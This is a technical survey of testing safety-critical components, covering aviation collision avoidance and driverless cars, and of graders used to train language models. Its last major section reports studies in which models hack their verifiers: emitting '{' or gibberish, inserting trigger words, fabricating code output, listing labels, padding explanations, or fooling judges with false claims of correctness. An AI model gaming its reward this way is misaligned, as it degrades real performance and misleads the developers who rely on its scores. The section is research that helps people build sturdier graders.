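The last step uses the approximation $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$ for small $p$. Statisticians call the result the rule of three, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley. After 2,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate at 95% confidence is 3/2,000, or about one in 667. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

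The rule also works for hours of operation. Civil aviation commonly allows at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, so a tester would need three billion hours without a failure to support the claim that a component meets this limit. A thousand copies of the component, running continuously, would take about 340 years to accumulate those hours. The world's jet airliners fly more than 75 million hours a year, according to Katz and colleagues, so they would take about 40 years. If one failure occurred during the test, the tester would need about 4.7 billion hours in total.

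Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made a similar calculation at NASA for a failure probability of one in a billion per ten-hour mission. One copy of the system would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running at once would take an average of 114 years to produce one. They also considered whether engineers could fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. For one program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs before the software met the target, and that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

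It is much easier to show that a component misses a target error rate than to show that it meets one. The National Academies describe an error rate of one in a billion as a common baseline for safety-critical systems, and contrast it with the 97% accuracy of the best image classifier on ImageNet. Testing that classifier on a hundred pictures has a 95% chance of exposing at least one error.

Simulation helps because a computer can skip the uneventful hours. EUROCONTROL's simulated encounters for ACAS Xa represented about 30 billion flight hours, ten times what the rule of three requires for the aviation target. But simulated hours support a claim about real flights only as far as the encounter model resembles real traffic. The rule of three also assumes that the component stays the same. After engineers retrain a network or edit a hand-written rule, they need to argue that the change did not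 make the component worse before relying on earlier tests.

### Prior knowledge and zero failures

The bound is a poor estimate of the failure rate. Suppose a new component has passed 1,000 tests without a failure, while the old one has failed ten times in 10,000. Someone who compares the new component's bound of 0.3% with the old one's observed rate of 0.1% in a risk calculation will reject the new component simply because it has had fewer tests. Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that such attempts to be conservative can backfire when the numbers are used in a later decision. They recommend a Bayesian calculation, which combines the test results with what the tester already knew.

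Prior knowledge can matter a great deal when comparing learned and hand-specified components. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) point out in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* that engineers can sometimes regard conventional safety-critical software as "possibly perfect", meaning that it may contain no faults. Bensalem and colleagues consider this unlikely for neural networks, whose failures are easy to find.

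Suppose a network and a hand-written program have each passed $n = 1{,}000$ tests without failing. If the tester initially treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely for the network, its expected failure probability after the tests is $1/(n+2)$, about one in 1,000. If the tester initially gives the program a 50% chance of being perfect and otherwise makes the same assumption, the program's expected failure probability after the tests is $1/(n+2)^2$, about one in a million.

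The test results are identical, so the thousandfold difference comes entirely from the assumption about perfection. A tester who makes this assumption about the written program has to justify it with evidence from outside the tests. The tester could not make it about TCAS, for example, because its near collisions in simulation are documented.

### Telling two components apart

A comparison needs enough cases to detect a difference. For two components with failure probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, tested on separate random cases, the number of cases per component is about

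$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, meaning the test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size.

For the LLCEM results given earlier (2.179 near collisions per 10,000 with TCAS and 1.744 with ACAS Xa), the formula gives about 1.6 million encounters for each system, so the test's nearly six million were more than enough. If all of them counted equally, the observed difference would be more than five standard errors even without pairing.

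Detecting a difference between two components depends more on the number of failures than on the number of encounters. In 1.6 million encounters, TCAS would have about 350 near collisions and ACAS Xa about 280. Detecting a reduction of one fifth takes roughly 350 failures by the worse component, however rare they are, while detecting a reduction of one half takes about 47. Katz and colleagues put the rate of real mid-air collisions at about one per 650 million flight hours for jet airliners. At that rate, the world's jets would take about 3,000 years to have 350 collisions, so we can't use accident records to find out whether ACAS Xa reduces collisions by a fifth compared with TCAS.

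Pairing reduces the requirement when both systems fail in the same encounters, as in the McNemar example. The bracket in the formula then shrinks to roughly the probability that one system fails and the other does not:

| Share of ACAS Xa's near collisions that also occur with TCAS | Encounters needed |
|---|---|
| None | 1.63 million |
| 50% | 0.90 million |
| 80% | 0.47 million |
| 100% | 0.18 million |

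Testers simulate every encounter once with each system, so the first row shows no saving over separate samples. Lee and colleagues found encounters that ended in a near collision only when the aircraft used ACAS Xa, so these two systems do not quite reach the limit in the last row.

### Counting crashes on the road

Cars crash often enough for researchers to compare real accident rates. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two studies of Waymo's driverless taxis by Kusano and colleagues. The earlier study found that over 7.1 million miles, the taxis had 55% fewer police-reported crashes per mile than a human benchmark and 80% fewer crashes with any reported injury. The later study, from 2025, covers 56.7 million miles and separates crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

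Insurance claims give another count, which doesn't depend on police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the overall driving population, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with recent cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%.

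These differences are so large that a few million miles are enough to detect them. A difference in deaths is harder to detect. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles without a driver by the end of 2025. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a round figure for illustration, they would average 1.7 fatal crashes over that distance and have an 18% chance of having none. Even a record with no fatal crashes would therefore have been weak evidence about Waymo's fatal crash rate.

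The two counts being compared must also cover the same kinds of events and driving. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles and compares this with about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. It warns against relying on the comparison because its incidents include near misses and software anomalies and come from several jurisdictions, while the miles are from California alone. The difference could also be due to chance, since the rate is based on about 39 incidents and its 95% interval, roughly 1.2 to 2.3, includes the human figure.

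Waymo's results compare a whole service with human drivers, so they can't show which part of the software accounts for the difference. To compare two planners, the company would have to assign them at random to cars on the same streets. If the existing planner had 2.1 crashes per million miles and the new one had a fifth fewer, each would need about 168 million miles to detect the difference, nearly as much as Waymo's total driverless mileage up to the end of 2025. A safer fleet would need even more miles because it would have fewer crashes.

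### Importance sampling

Testers who can't run enough ordinary cases can make dangerous ones more frequent and correct for it afterwards. This method, *importance sampling*, draws each test case $x$ from a chosen distribution $q(x)$ instead of the real one, $p(x)$. The estimate of the failure probability is

$$\hat P=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[\text{failure on }x_i]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

The bracket equals 1 if the component fails and 0 if it doesn't. The fraction is the weight, which makes a failure count for less if the tester sampled that kind of case more often than it really occurs.

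For example, suppose one encounter in 1,000 involves a sharp turn, and component A fails in 10% of those encounters and in no others. Its true failure probability is one in 10,000. In 10,000 ordinary encounters, a tester would expect one failure and have a 37% chance of seeing none. If the tester makes half the encounters sharp turns, A fails about 500 times. Each failure has a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 500 × 0.002 ÷ 10,000, or one in 10,000. The standard error is about 4% of the true value. Ordinary sampling would need about five million encounters to reach the same precision. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) gives the general rule that ordinary sampling requires about $10^{r+2}$ runs for an error of 10% when the failure probability is $10^{-r}$.

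A comparison can mislead if the tester chooses $q$ with only one component's failures in mind. Suppose component B handles sharp turns but fails in 20% of slow overtakes, which also make up one encounter in 1,000. B is then twice as likely to fail as A. But the tester knows only about A's problem and chooses a $q$ in which slow overtakes make up one encounter in 100,000. A sample of 10,000 encounters will probably contain no slow overtakes.

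In 98% of such studies, B has no failures, so the estimate of its failure probability and the standard error are both zero. In most of the rest, B fails once, and because that failure has a weight of 100, the estimate jumps to 1%, fifty times the true value. The estimates are correct on average, but a tester who runs the study once will almost certainly conclude that B is safer. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies the method to language models, calls this problem under-coverage and warns that the estimate can collapse even as the sampled failures become more frequent.

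A simple remedy is to mix distributions. The tester could draw a third of the encounters from ordinary traffic, a third from sharp turns and a third from slow overtakes. A would then fail about 333 times and B about 667 times, and the weights would recover both probabilities. Drawing a third of the encounters from ordinary traffic also keeps every weight at 3 or below, so a failure of an unexpected kind cannot dominate the estimate. The ordinary traffic may still be too small a sample to reveal such a failure.

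Finding a good distribution by hand is hard. Katz and colleagues describe the cross-entropy method, which adapts the distribution over several rounds of simulation. To compare two components, testers should run this method for each one and then sample from both resulting distributions.

Recent work has improved the estimates, though mostly for moderately rare events. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) introduces a method that adapts several distributions at once. It reports accurate results in numerical examples for failure probabilities from one in 100 to one in 100,000, which are still far higher than one in a billion. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes error bounds that hold for a limited number of samples, which would be useful in cases like B's, where the usual standard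 error is misleading.

### Adaptive stress testing

To repair a component, engineers need examples of its failures more than they need the probability that it will fail. *Adaptive stress testing* finds these examples with a reinforcement-learning program that controls the random events in a simulator, such as gusts of wind or another pilot's manoeuvres. The program earns a reward for causing a failure with events that are as likely as possible.

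In Lee and colleagues' version, the reward at each moment is

$$R=\begin{cases}R_E & \text{at the end, if there was a near collision}\\-d & \text{at the end, if there was none}\\\log p(x\mid s) & \text{at every earlier step}\end{cases}$$

Here $R_E$ is a fixed bonus, $d$ is the smallest distance between the aircraft, and $p(x\mid s)$ is the probability density of the random event $x$ in situation $s$. The program uses the distance to determine which of two harmless encounters came closer to a collision. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so among the paths that end in a near collision, the most likely has the highest total. For instance, the logarithms for three events with probability 0.1 each add up to −6.9, while those for one event with probability 0.01 and two with probability 0.9 add up to −4.8, so the program would choose the second path.

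The FAA supplied the collision-avoidance software in compiled form, so the researchers could not see its internal state. Their search controls only the seeds of the random-number generator. It builds a tree of seed sequences by returning to promising branches, trying new seeds from there and completing each encounter at random. Engineers can replay a sequence of seeds to examine a failure.

Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters with an early version of ACAS Xa and found a near collision in 18. Ordinary random simulation with the same computing time found none. The search also found near collisions in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. In some of these, all three crews received the same instruction and the aircraft approached each other without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew that coordinating aircraft in pairs could cause this, and were working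 on the problem for both ACAS X and TCAS.

The 18% is the search's success rate, not the share of encounters that end in a near collision, and it would change with more computing time. A search also covers only the events that the simulator can vary. Here the sensors had no noise and every pilot obeyed advisories after a fixed delay, so the search could not have found failures caused by a crew that ignored its advisory throughout.

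### Stress testing a commercial truck

Until recently, researchers had tried such searches mainly on simple academic driving programs. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, applied two such searches to a commercial truck planner that uses a hierarchy of rules to select paths and then optimises those paths. In the simulated scenario, a vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck while random errors distort the position the truck perceives.

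| Method | Runs | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary random simulation | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Diffusion-based failure sampling | 300 | 3.1% |

Applying the rule of three to the first row gives an upper bound of about 0.15% on the collision probability in this scenario. The simple IDM planner collided in 40.1% of ordinary random runs, so telling those two planners apart requires no special method.

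Diffusion-based failure sampling repeatedly generates patterns of sensor error, keeps the 30% that bring the truck closest to the other vehicle and trains a network on them. It found far fewer collisions than adaptive stress testing, which tended to repeat nearly the same pattern, but its collisions were more varied and much more likely under the assumed sensor errors. A tester who wanted a list of realistic weaknesses would therefore probably choose diffusion-based sampling, unless the number of collisions mattered more.

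The share of runs with a collision depends heavily on how well the search is tuned. When Warner and colleagues changed only the learning rate of adaptive stress testing, the share ranged from 3% to 96% against the same planner. A search may suit one component better than the other, as with the falsification tools for industrial controllers, so testers should tune it separately for each component, with the same budget.

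Evaluators should also check whether any planner could have avoided a collision. Diffusion-based sampling found nine collisions. In four of them, the truck would have had to brake harder than 7 metres per second squared to avoid the collision, which was physically impossible. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

### Searching for differences

To compare two components, engineers need the cases that only one of them handles. *Differential adaptive stress testing* runs two simulators side by side, identical except for the component, and feeds both the same seeds. The search maximises the sum of these rewards:

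| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Tested system has a near collision | $+R_E$ |
| Tested system has none | minus its smallest distance |
| Baseline has a near collision | $-R_E$ |
| Baseline has none | plus its smallest distance |
| Each step, in both simulators | log-probability of the random events |

Suppose $R_E$ is 10,000 and distances are measured in feet. If the tested system has a near collision and the baseline keeps the aircraft 900 feet apart, the outcome scores 10,900. If both have a near collision, the outcome scores zero, which steers the search away from encounters that no system could resolve.

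Lee and colleagues used this method to look for near collisions with ACAS Xa that TCAS would have prevented. They searched from 2,700 starting situations and kept the ten best paths from each, 27,000 in all. Only 28 paths, from ten starting situations, contained such a near collision, and they judged all of them to be rare in operation.

In one of these encounters, the aircraft approached each other vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second. TCAS issued no resolution advisory, and the aircraft passed without a near collision. ACAS Xa advised both crews to level off, but they could not do so before the aircraft crossed in altitude. It then strengthened the advisory in the original direction, which now brought the aircraft closer together and contributed to a near collision.

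The three published examples have probability densities of $2.7\times10^{-4}$, $4.3\times10^{-11}$ and $1.7\times10^{-19}$, the last for the encounter just described. These densities can rank paths within one model, but they are not probabilities of occurrence. They depend on the units and on how many random events a path contains. In the second example, it is also unclear whether real aircraft could reach the starting positions.

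The researchers then searched for near collisions that occurred under TCAS but that ACAS Xa would have prevented. With the same settings and another 2,700 starting situations, they found 39 such paths from 22 of the situations. In one, TCAS cleared its advisories after the aircraft had crossed horizontally, but both aircraft kept turning, met a second time and received new advisories too late.

It is essential to search in both directions. Each system has weaknesses that the other lacks, so either result alone would look like a case against the tested system. Lee and colleagues find it reassuring that the search found 39% more near-collision paths for TCAS, which agrees with ordinary simulations. This agreement is weak support, because up to ten paths share a starting situation and are far from independent. Counting starting situations gives 22 against 10, with a p-value of about 0.05. Both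 counts measure how often a search succeeded, so neither is an estimate of relative risk.

Another limitation is that the two runs share seeds but still diverge once the advisories differ, as in other closed-loop tests. The search may then find a sequence of seeds that is unlucky for one system and lucky for the other. Repeating each case with many new seeds from the point of divergence would show how much of the difference in outcomes comes from the systems' logic.

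To find out whether a weakness matters, testers have to estimate how often it would cause failures. They can describe the conditions that the failures share and check how common those conditions are in recorded traffic or in the encounter model. Suppose that both aircraft approach vertically at more than 70 feet per second in one in 100,000 encounters. Even if ACAS Xa failed in every one of these, the failures would add at most 0.1 near collisions per 10,000 encounters. Its measured advantage over TCAS on LLCEM encounters is more than four times that.

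## Rule-based and learned graders in language-model training

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning to search for a component's failures. A grader in language-model training faces a similar search throughout training, because the language model earns reward whenever the grader accepts a wrong answer. By contrast, the drivers around a self-driving car don't normally learn to exploit its planner's errors. Testing a grader therefore also requires measuring its errors again after a model has trained against it.

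In a typical training step, the model writes several answers to the same question and the grader gives each a reward of 1 or 0. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), then compares each reward $r_i$ with those of the whole group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

The algorithm makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and those with a negative $A_i$ less likely. If the grader accepts two answers out of eight, each accepted answer gets about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. If it accepts all eight or none, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. The algorithm receives only the rewards, so if the grader accepts a wrong answer, the algorithm reinforces it as strongly as a right one.

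Graders that decide whether an answer earns reward are also called *verifiers*. Rule-based verifiers include answer matchers, which compare the final answer to a maths problem with a reference answer, and unit tests, which run the model's code on chosen inputs and check the outputs. Learned verifiers include reward models, which developers train on human preferences or labels, and language-model judges, which follow written instructions. A generative judge writes its reasoning before its verdict, while a discriminative judge gives only the verdict. In a common hybrid, a language model rechecks the answers that the rules reject.

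### Error rates and average reward

Let $f$ be the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, and $g$ the false negative rate, the share of correct answers that it rejects. If a fraction $p$ of the model's answers is correct, the average reward is

$$p(1-g)+(1-p)f=f+(1-f-g)\,p$$

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies, list error rates for two verifiers on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. A rule-based checker had $f=0$ and $g=0.104$, and a language-model verifier had $f=0.336$ and $g=0.162$. These are the average rewards if the share of correct answers rises from 50% to 60%:

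| Verifier | 50% correct | 60% correct | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 0.448 | 0.538 | 0.090 |
| Language model | 0.587 | 0.637 | 0.050 |

The language-model verifier gives a higher reward at both levels, but its reward responds less to real improvement. The factor $1-f-g$ determines how strongly the reward responds. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses random errors and predicts that training improves the model when this factor is positive, has no systematic effect when it is zero, and makes the model worse when it is negative. As long as the factor stays positive, more errors slow the improvement but do not change the model's final performance.

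Experiments partly support this. In one that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which leaves a factor of 0.2. The model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were correct. However, a different model collapsed when the researchers reversed 30% of the rewards. In tests on code, false positives did more harm than false negatives. With the factor held at 0.3, models scored 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives.

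### How training changes the error rates

The formula is correct at any moment, but it predicts the effect of training only if $f$ and $g$ stay the same. Training can change them by shifting the distribution of answers, even though nobody edits the grader.

Suppose a grader accepts 2% of wrong answers ($f$) and rejects 10% of correct ones ($g$). If half the answers are correct, the average reward is 0.46. The model then learns to write a kind of wrong answer that the grader accepts. If $f$ rises to 40% while the share of correct answers falls to 40%, the average reward rises to 0.36 + 0.24 = 0.60, even though the model has got worse. This is reward hacking, which also affected the self-play planners at traffic lights. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports that reward rose while correctness fell in a real language model.

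Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested which errors lead to this. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, where a program can check the answer exactly, and added one type of error at a time to the check. The percentages are final accuracies Gupta and Joshi list for this experiment, where training with the exact check reached 85.6%.

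| Error added to the exact check | Effect on the model |
|---|---|
| Random mistakes | Learns more slowly, ends at a similar level |
| Rejects correct answers in one common format | Learns more slowly, ends at a similar level |
| Accepts answers that are nearly right | Stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops improving at 64.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Collapses to 0.6% |

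Learning to use the word "Certainly" does little damage to a model's arithmetic, because the model can put the word in front of its ordinary working. To get "python" into its answers, the model learned to write code and make up the output instead of doing the arithmetic. When the grader accepted nearly right answers, $f$ reached almost 100% by about step 50. Nearly every answer then earned the reward, so the model had little left to learn from.

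These outcomes depended on whether the model could find the trigger and how much using it interfered with solving the task. The false positive rate before training did not predict them. Training collapsed in some cases where $f$ was initially very low because few answers happened to contain the trigger.

### Rules and models as graders in mathematics

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested real verifiers on fixed answers and then in training. They gathered 8,000 fixed answers, two for each of 1,000 questions from each of four collections of maths problems. GPT-4o decided whether each answer matched the reference. Two people checked a sample of 1,000 verdicts and agreed with nearly all of them.

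The three rule-based verifiers rarely accepted a wrong answer. At least 98% of the answers they accepted were correct, even on an additional collection of general science questions. But they rejected many correct answers, as these values of $g$ show for answers from one strong model:

| Rule-based verifier | Math | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 8% | 14% | 11% | 22% | 65% |
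| Qwen-Math | 5% | 6% | 6% | 14% | 42% |
| Hugging Face | 5% | 6% | 5% | 12% | 53% |

In one case, a rule-based grader rejected a model's answer of 45° because the reference answer was π/4, which is the same angle. Verl does worst of the three rule-based graders because it mainly compares strings of characters, while the other two can interpret mathematical notation. The rules also rejected a larger share of correct answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems with more complicated answers.

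A precision of 99% means that 99% of accepted answers are correct, not that $f$, the share of wrong answers accepted, is 1%. Suppose a verifier with this precision accepts 88% of correct answers. If half of all answers are correct, $f$ is about 0.9%. If 90% are correct, $f$ is 8%, because there are far fewer wrong answers to accept. Developers should therefore calculate $f$ directly from the wrong answers.

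Huang and colleagues next added language models to the Hugging Face rules, in the hybrid arrangement described above. They also tried to fool each language model with false answers to 471 problems, for example by starting the answer with a claim that it was correct. The accuracy figures below are for Skywork-OR1:

| Model added to the rules | Correct answers accepted | Precision | Fooled by misleading opening | Hacked in training |
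|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 98.8% | Not tested | No |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, as released | 90.3% | 95.4% | 21.7% | No |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, fine-tuned | 93.3% | 95.9% | 35.0% | Yes |
| general-verifier | 97.6% | 98.0% | 22.1% | No |
| xVerify-3B | 95.8% | 98.9% | 0.2% | No |

Every hybrid accepted more correct answers than the rules alone, but a language model without the rules was not always better. Used alone, the released DeepSeek model accepted only 72.1% of correct answers.

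For the training runs, they started with the same 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-7B, and changed the verifier. They scored the maths runs on the average of six benchmarks and the science run on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions:

| Training questions | Before training | Rules | Hybrid without hacking | Hybrid with the fine-tuned DeepSeek model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepscaleR | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.3 | 55.6 |
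| Skywork-OR1 | 41.0 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| General science | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

The hybrid grader that showed no reward hacking used the released DeepSeek model on DeepscaleR and general-verifier on the other two datasets. It outperformed the rules on all three, with the largest gain on science, where the rules rejected the most correct answers. On DeepscaleR, it increased training time by about a quarter.

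With the fine-tuned DeepSeek model as grader, the reward jumped after about 450 steps on DeepscaleR, while the reward assigned by GPT-4o fell steeply. The model in training had learned to earn reward with a single character such as "{" or with long stretches of gibberish. The table gives each run's best score, so the 55.6 does not reflect the later collapse.

The hybrid could not prevent this because the language model makes the final decision on answers the rules reject. The rules correctly rejected "{", but the language model then accepted it. This kind of hybrid reduces false negatives but adds the language model's false positives.

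Fine-tuning made the DeepSeek model more accurate on fixed data but a worse grader in training. Fine-tuning does not always have this effect, since general-verifier is also a fine-tuned generative model and produced good results. The released DeepSeek model was easy to fool, but the model in training did not hack it, perhaps because that model was too weak to find flaws that a stronger one might exploit.

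The discriminative verifier, xVerify-3B, was hardest to fool. In a training run on DeepscaleR, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. Huang and colleagues suggest that a generative judge is easier to attack because a misleading answer can steer the reasoning it writes before its verdict. They recommend rule-based graders where these miss few correct answers, and discriminative models where developers need a learned grader.

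### Written rules applied by a language model

Many tasks, such as refusing a dangerous request politely, have no reference answer for a program to match. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar et al., 2024) describes OpenAI's early solution, in which people write the criteria and a language model decides whether an answer meets them. According to The Decoder's *Rule-Based Rewards*, OpenAI said it had used the method since GPT-4.

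The researchers divided their safety policy into short propositions that are either true or false, such as "Response contains a short apology." They also wrote rules about which combinations are desirable. When a request calls for a refusal, for instance, an answer that refuses without judging the user ranks above one that refuses and criticises. A language model estimates the probability $\phi_i$ that each proposition is true, and the total reward is

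$$R_{\text{total}}=R_{\text{helpfulness}}+\sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

An ordinary reward model supplies $R_{\text{helpfulness}}$. An algorithm fits the weights $w_i$ to artificial examples so that answers score higher when they follow the written rules more closely. The grader is therefore partly learned and partly hand-specified, like other trained models that follow written instructions.

The grader's accuracy depended heavily on its learned part, the language model. On 518 answers that the researchers labelled by hand, the smallest model judged the propositions correctly 43.8% of the time and the largest 93.6%. The researchers had used these same answers to adjust the grader's instructions, so its accuracy on new answers may be lower.

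A model trained with these rewards scored 97.1 on a measure that combines safety with usefulness. A model trained on human safety feedback scored 91.7, mainly because it refused too many harmless requests, and one trained only to be helpful scored 95.8. These results are now dated, but developers still combine written criteria with a language-model judge.

### A weak and a strong grader for the same rubric

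A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for one question, such as the facts a medical answer should mention. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions and varied only the language model that applied the rubrics. The weak grader was GPT-4o-mini and the strong one was GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 formed a reference panel that was not used in training.

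Before training, the graders compared with the panel's majority as follows:

| Share of all criteria | Weak, medical | Strong, medical | Weak, science | Strong, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same verdict as the panel | 82.9% | 92.1% | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Only the grader accepts | 10.3% | 4.8% | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Only the panel accepts | 6.8% | 3.2% | 4.4% | 2.4% |

The study calls the last two rows false positive and false negative rates, but each column adds up to 100%, so they are shares of all criteria. They can't be used as $f$ and $g$ in the formula for the average reward, because $f$ is a share of the wrong answers and $g$ is a share of the correct answers.

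Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues examined the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit. They counted a credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it. With the weak grader, the share of wrong credits rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

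The difference also appeared on HealthBench, an outside test of medical answers. The model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end of training. The weak grader's own reward did not indicate when to stop.

Even training with the strong grader did not produce answers that judges preferred overall. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when it used the medical rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

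The rubrics are the likely reason. About 90% of their weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% rewarded being correct or leaving something out, so the model could raise its score by writing long answers that mentioned everything. A better grader can't correct this because it applies the same incomplete criteria more accurately.

Mahmoud and colleagues had only enough computing power for one run per setting, and the language models on the panel may make the same errors as the graders. Such shared errors are less of a concern for the rubric finding, because the same panel gave opposite verdicts with and without the rubric.

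### Are rules safe from hacking?

Practitioners often prefer rules because they are harder for a model to cheat. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, argues that a program returns the same score every time using almost no compute, while a learned reward model is an approximation whose errors the model being trained can exploit. The maths results support this for answer matching, where almost every accepted answer was right. The argument is weaker when a rule checks something that is only correlated with a correct solution.

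*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes models exploiting a rule-based grader on logic puzzles. Each model must write a general rule that explains a set of labelled examples, and a program checks whether its output gives every example the right label. Models trained with verifiable rewards, including GPT-5, often listed the label of each example instead of finding a rule, and the program accepted the list. Gupta and Joshi report that one model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks.

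The researchers closed the loophole with another rule. Their stricter program also applies the output to a version of the puzzle with the same logical structure but different names, where a general rule still works but a list of labels fails. In controlled training runs, the original check produced the shortcut and the stricter check eliminated it.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) provides the most exact test of a hand-written grader. A model had to explain why an access policy allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested, and only 124,416 requests are possible, so a program can work out exactly which features determined each decision. The true score combines precision, the share of cited features that mattered, with recall, how fully the explanation covers a sufficient set of reasons.

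The researchers trained the model with this exact score and with seven kinds of imperfect grader. Before training, they measured each grader's *selection error*, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, with a tie counting as half an error. The model started with a true score of 0.731. Where they ran the training twice, the table gives both results:

| Grader used in training | Selection error | True score after training |
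|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0 | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Language-model judge | 0.090 | 0.865 |
| Rule that rewards recall only | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Rule that rewards citing enough features | 0.208 | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Rule that checks only the decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |

Under the rule that rewarded citing enough features, the model learned to cite almost everything. If three features matter and an explanation cites those three plus five others, its precision is 3/8 and its recall is 1. The true score, the harmonic mean of the two, is about 0.55, but the rule gives the explanation full marks. The rule that checked only the decision gave the model nothing to learn from in 137 of the 150 training steps, because nearly every answer passed.

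The language-model judge did no measurable harm, although this result is from a single run. It read the explanations imperfectly but usually ranked them correctly, and the training algorithm depends mostly on the ranking. In this experiment, a learned grader was therefore safer than two deterministic rules.

The researchers repeated parts of the experiment with other software and another model. The rule that rewards citing enough features lowered the true score in all ten repeat runs, and by more than two standard errors in seven of them. However, the losses were between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally, and the researchers could not explain the difference. There is therefore good evidence that the rule lowers the true score on this task, but not for the size of the loss.

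Weak unit tests do not always lead to reward hacking. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied training on programming tasks whose tests passed some incorrect programs. Nearly half of the extra reward from these leaks went to programs with real bugs, but the share of such rewards did not grow, and accuracy on separate tests hardly changed.

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) offers an explanation for the conflicting results. In its experiments, hacking increased when many questions shared the same flaw, and the effect disappeared when each question had its own copy of the model. A gap in the tests for one programming task rewards a bug that helps only on that task, but if a grader accepts "{" as a correct answer to every question, each success makes the model more likely to try it on the next.

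Gupta and Joshi similarly conclude from 58 studies that the harm from grader errors depends less on how often they occur than on whether the model can learn to trigger the same error repeatedly. Answer-matching rules err mostly by rejecting correct answers, and language-model judges err mostly by accepting wrong ones, but both patterns have exceptions. One rule-based checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more. One reward model accepted only 2.0% of incorrect answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The evidence is narrow because 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

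### A protocol for comparing graders

Developers should start with fixed data and report $f$ and $g$ separately for each grader. The test answers should come from the model they are about to train, since a grader may handle another model's answers better. The test set should also include deliberate attempts to cheat, such as empty answers, gibberish, false claims of correctness and answers padded with everything that might be relevant. For program-based graders, *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends fuzzing, in which a tool generates many unusual inputs to expose defects before training begins. Selection error is also worth measuring to see whether a grader's mistakes change the ranking of answers.

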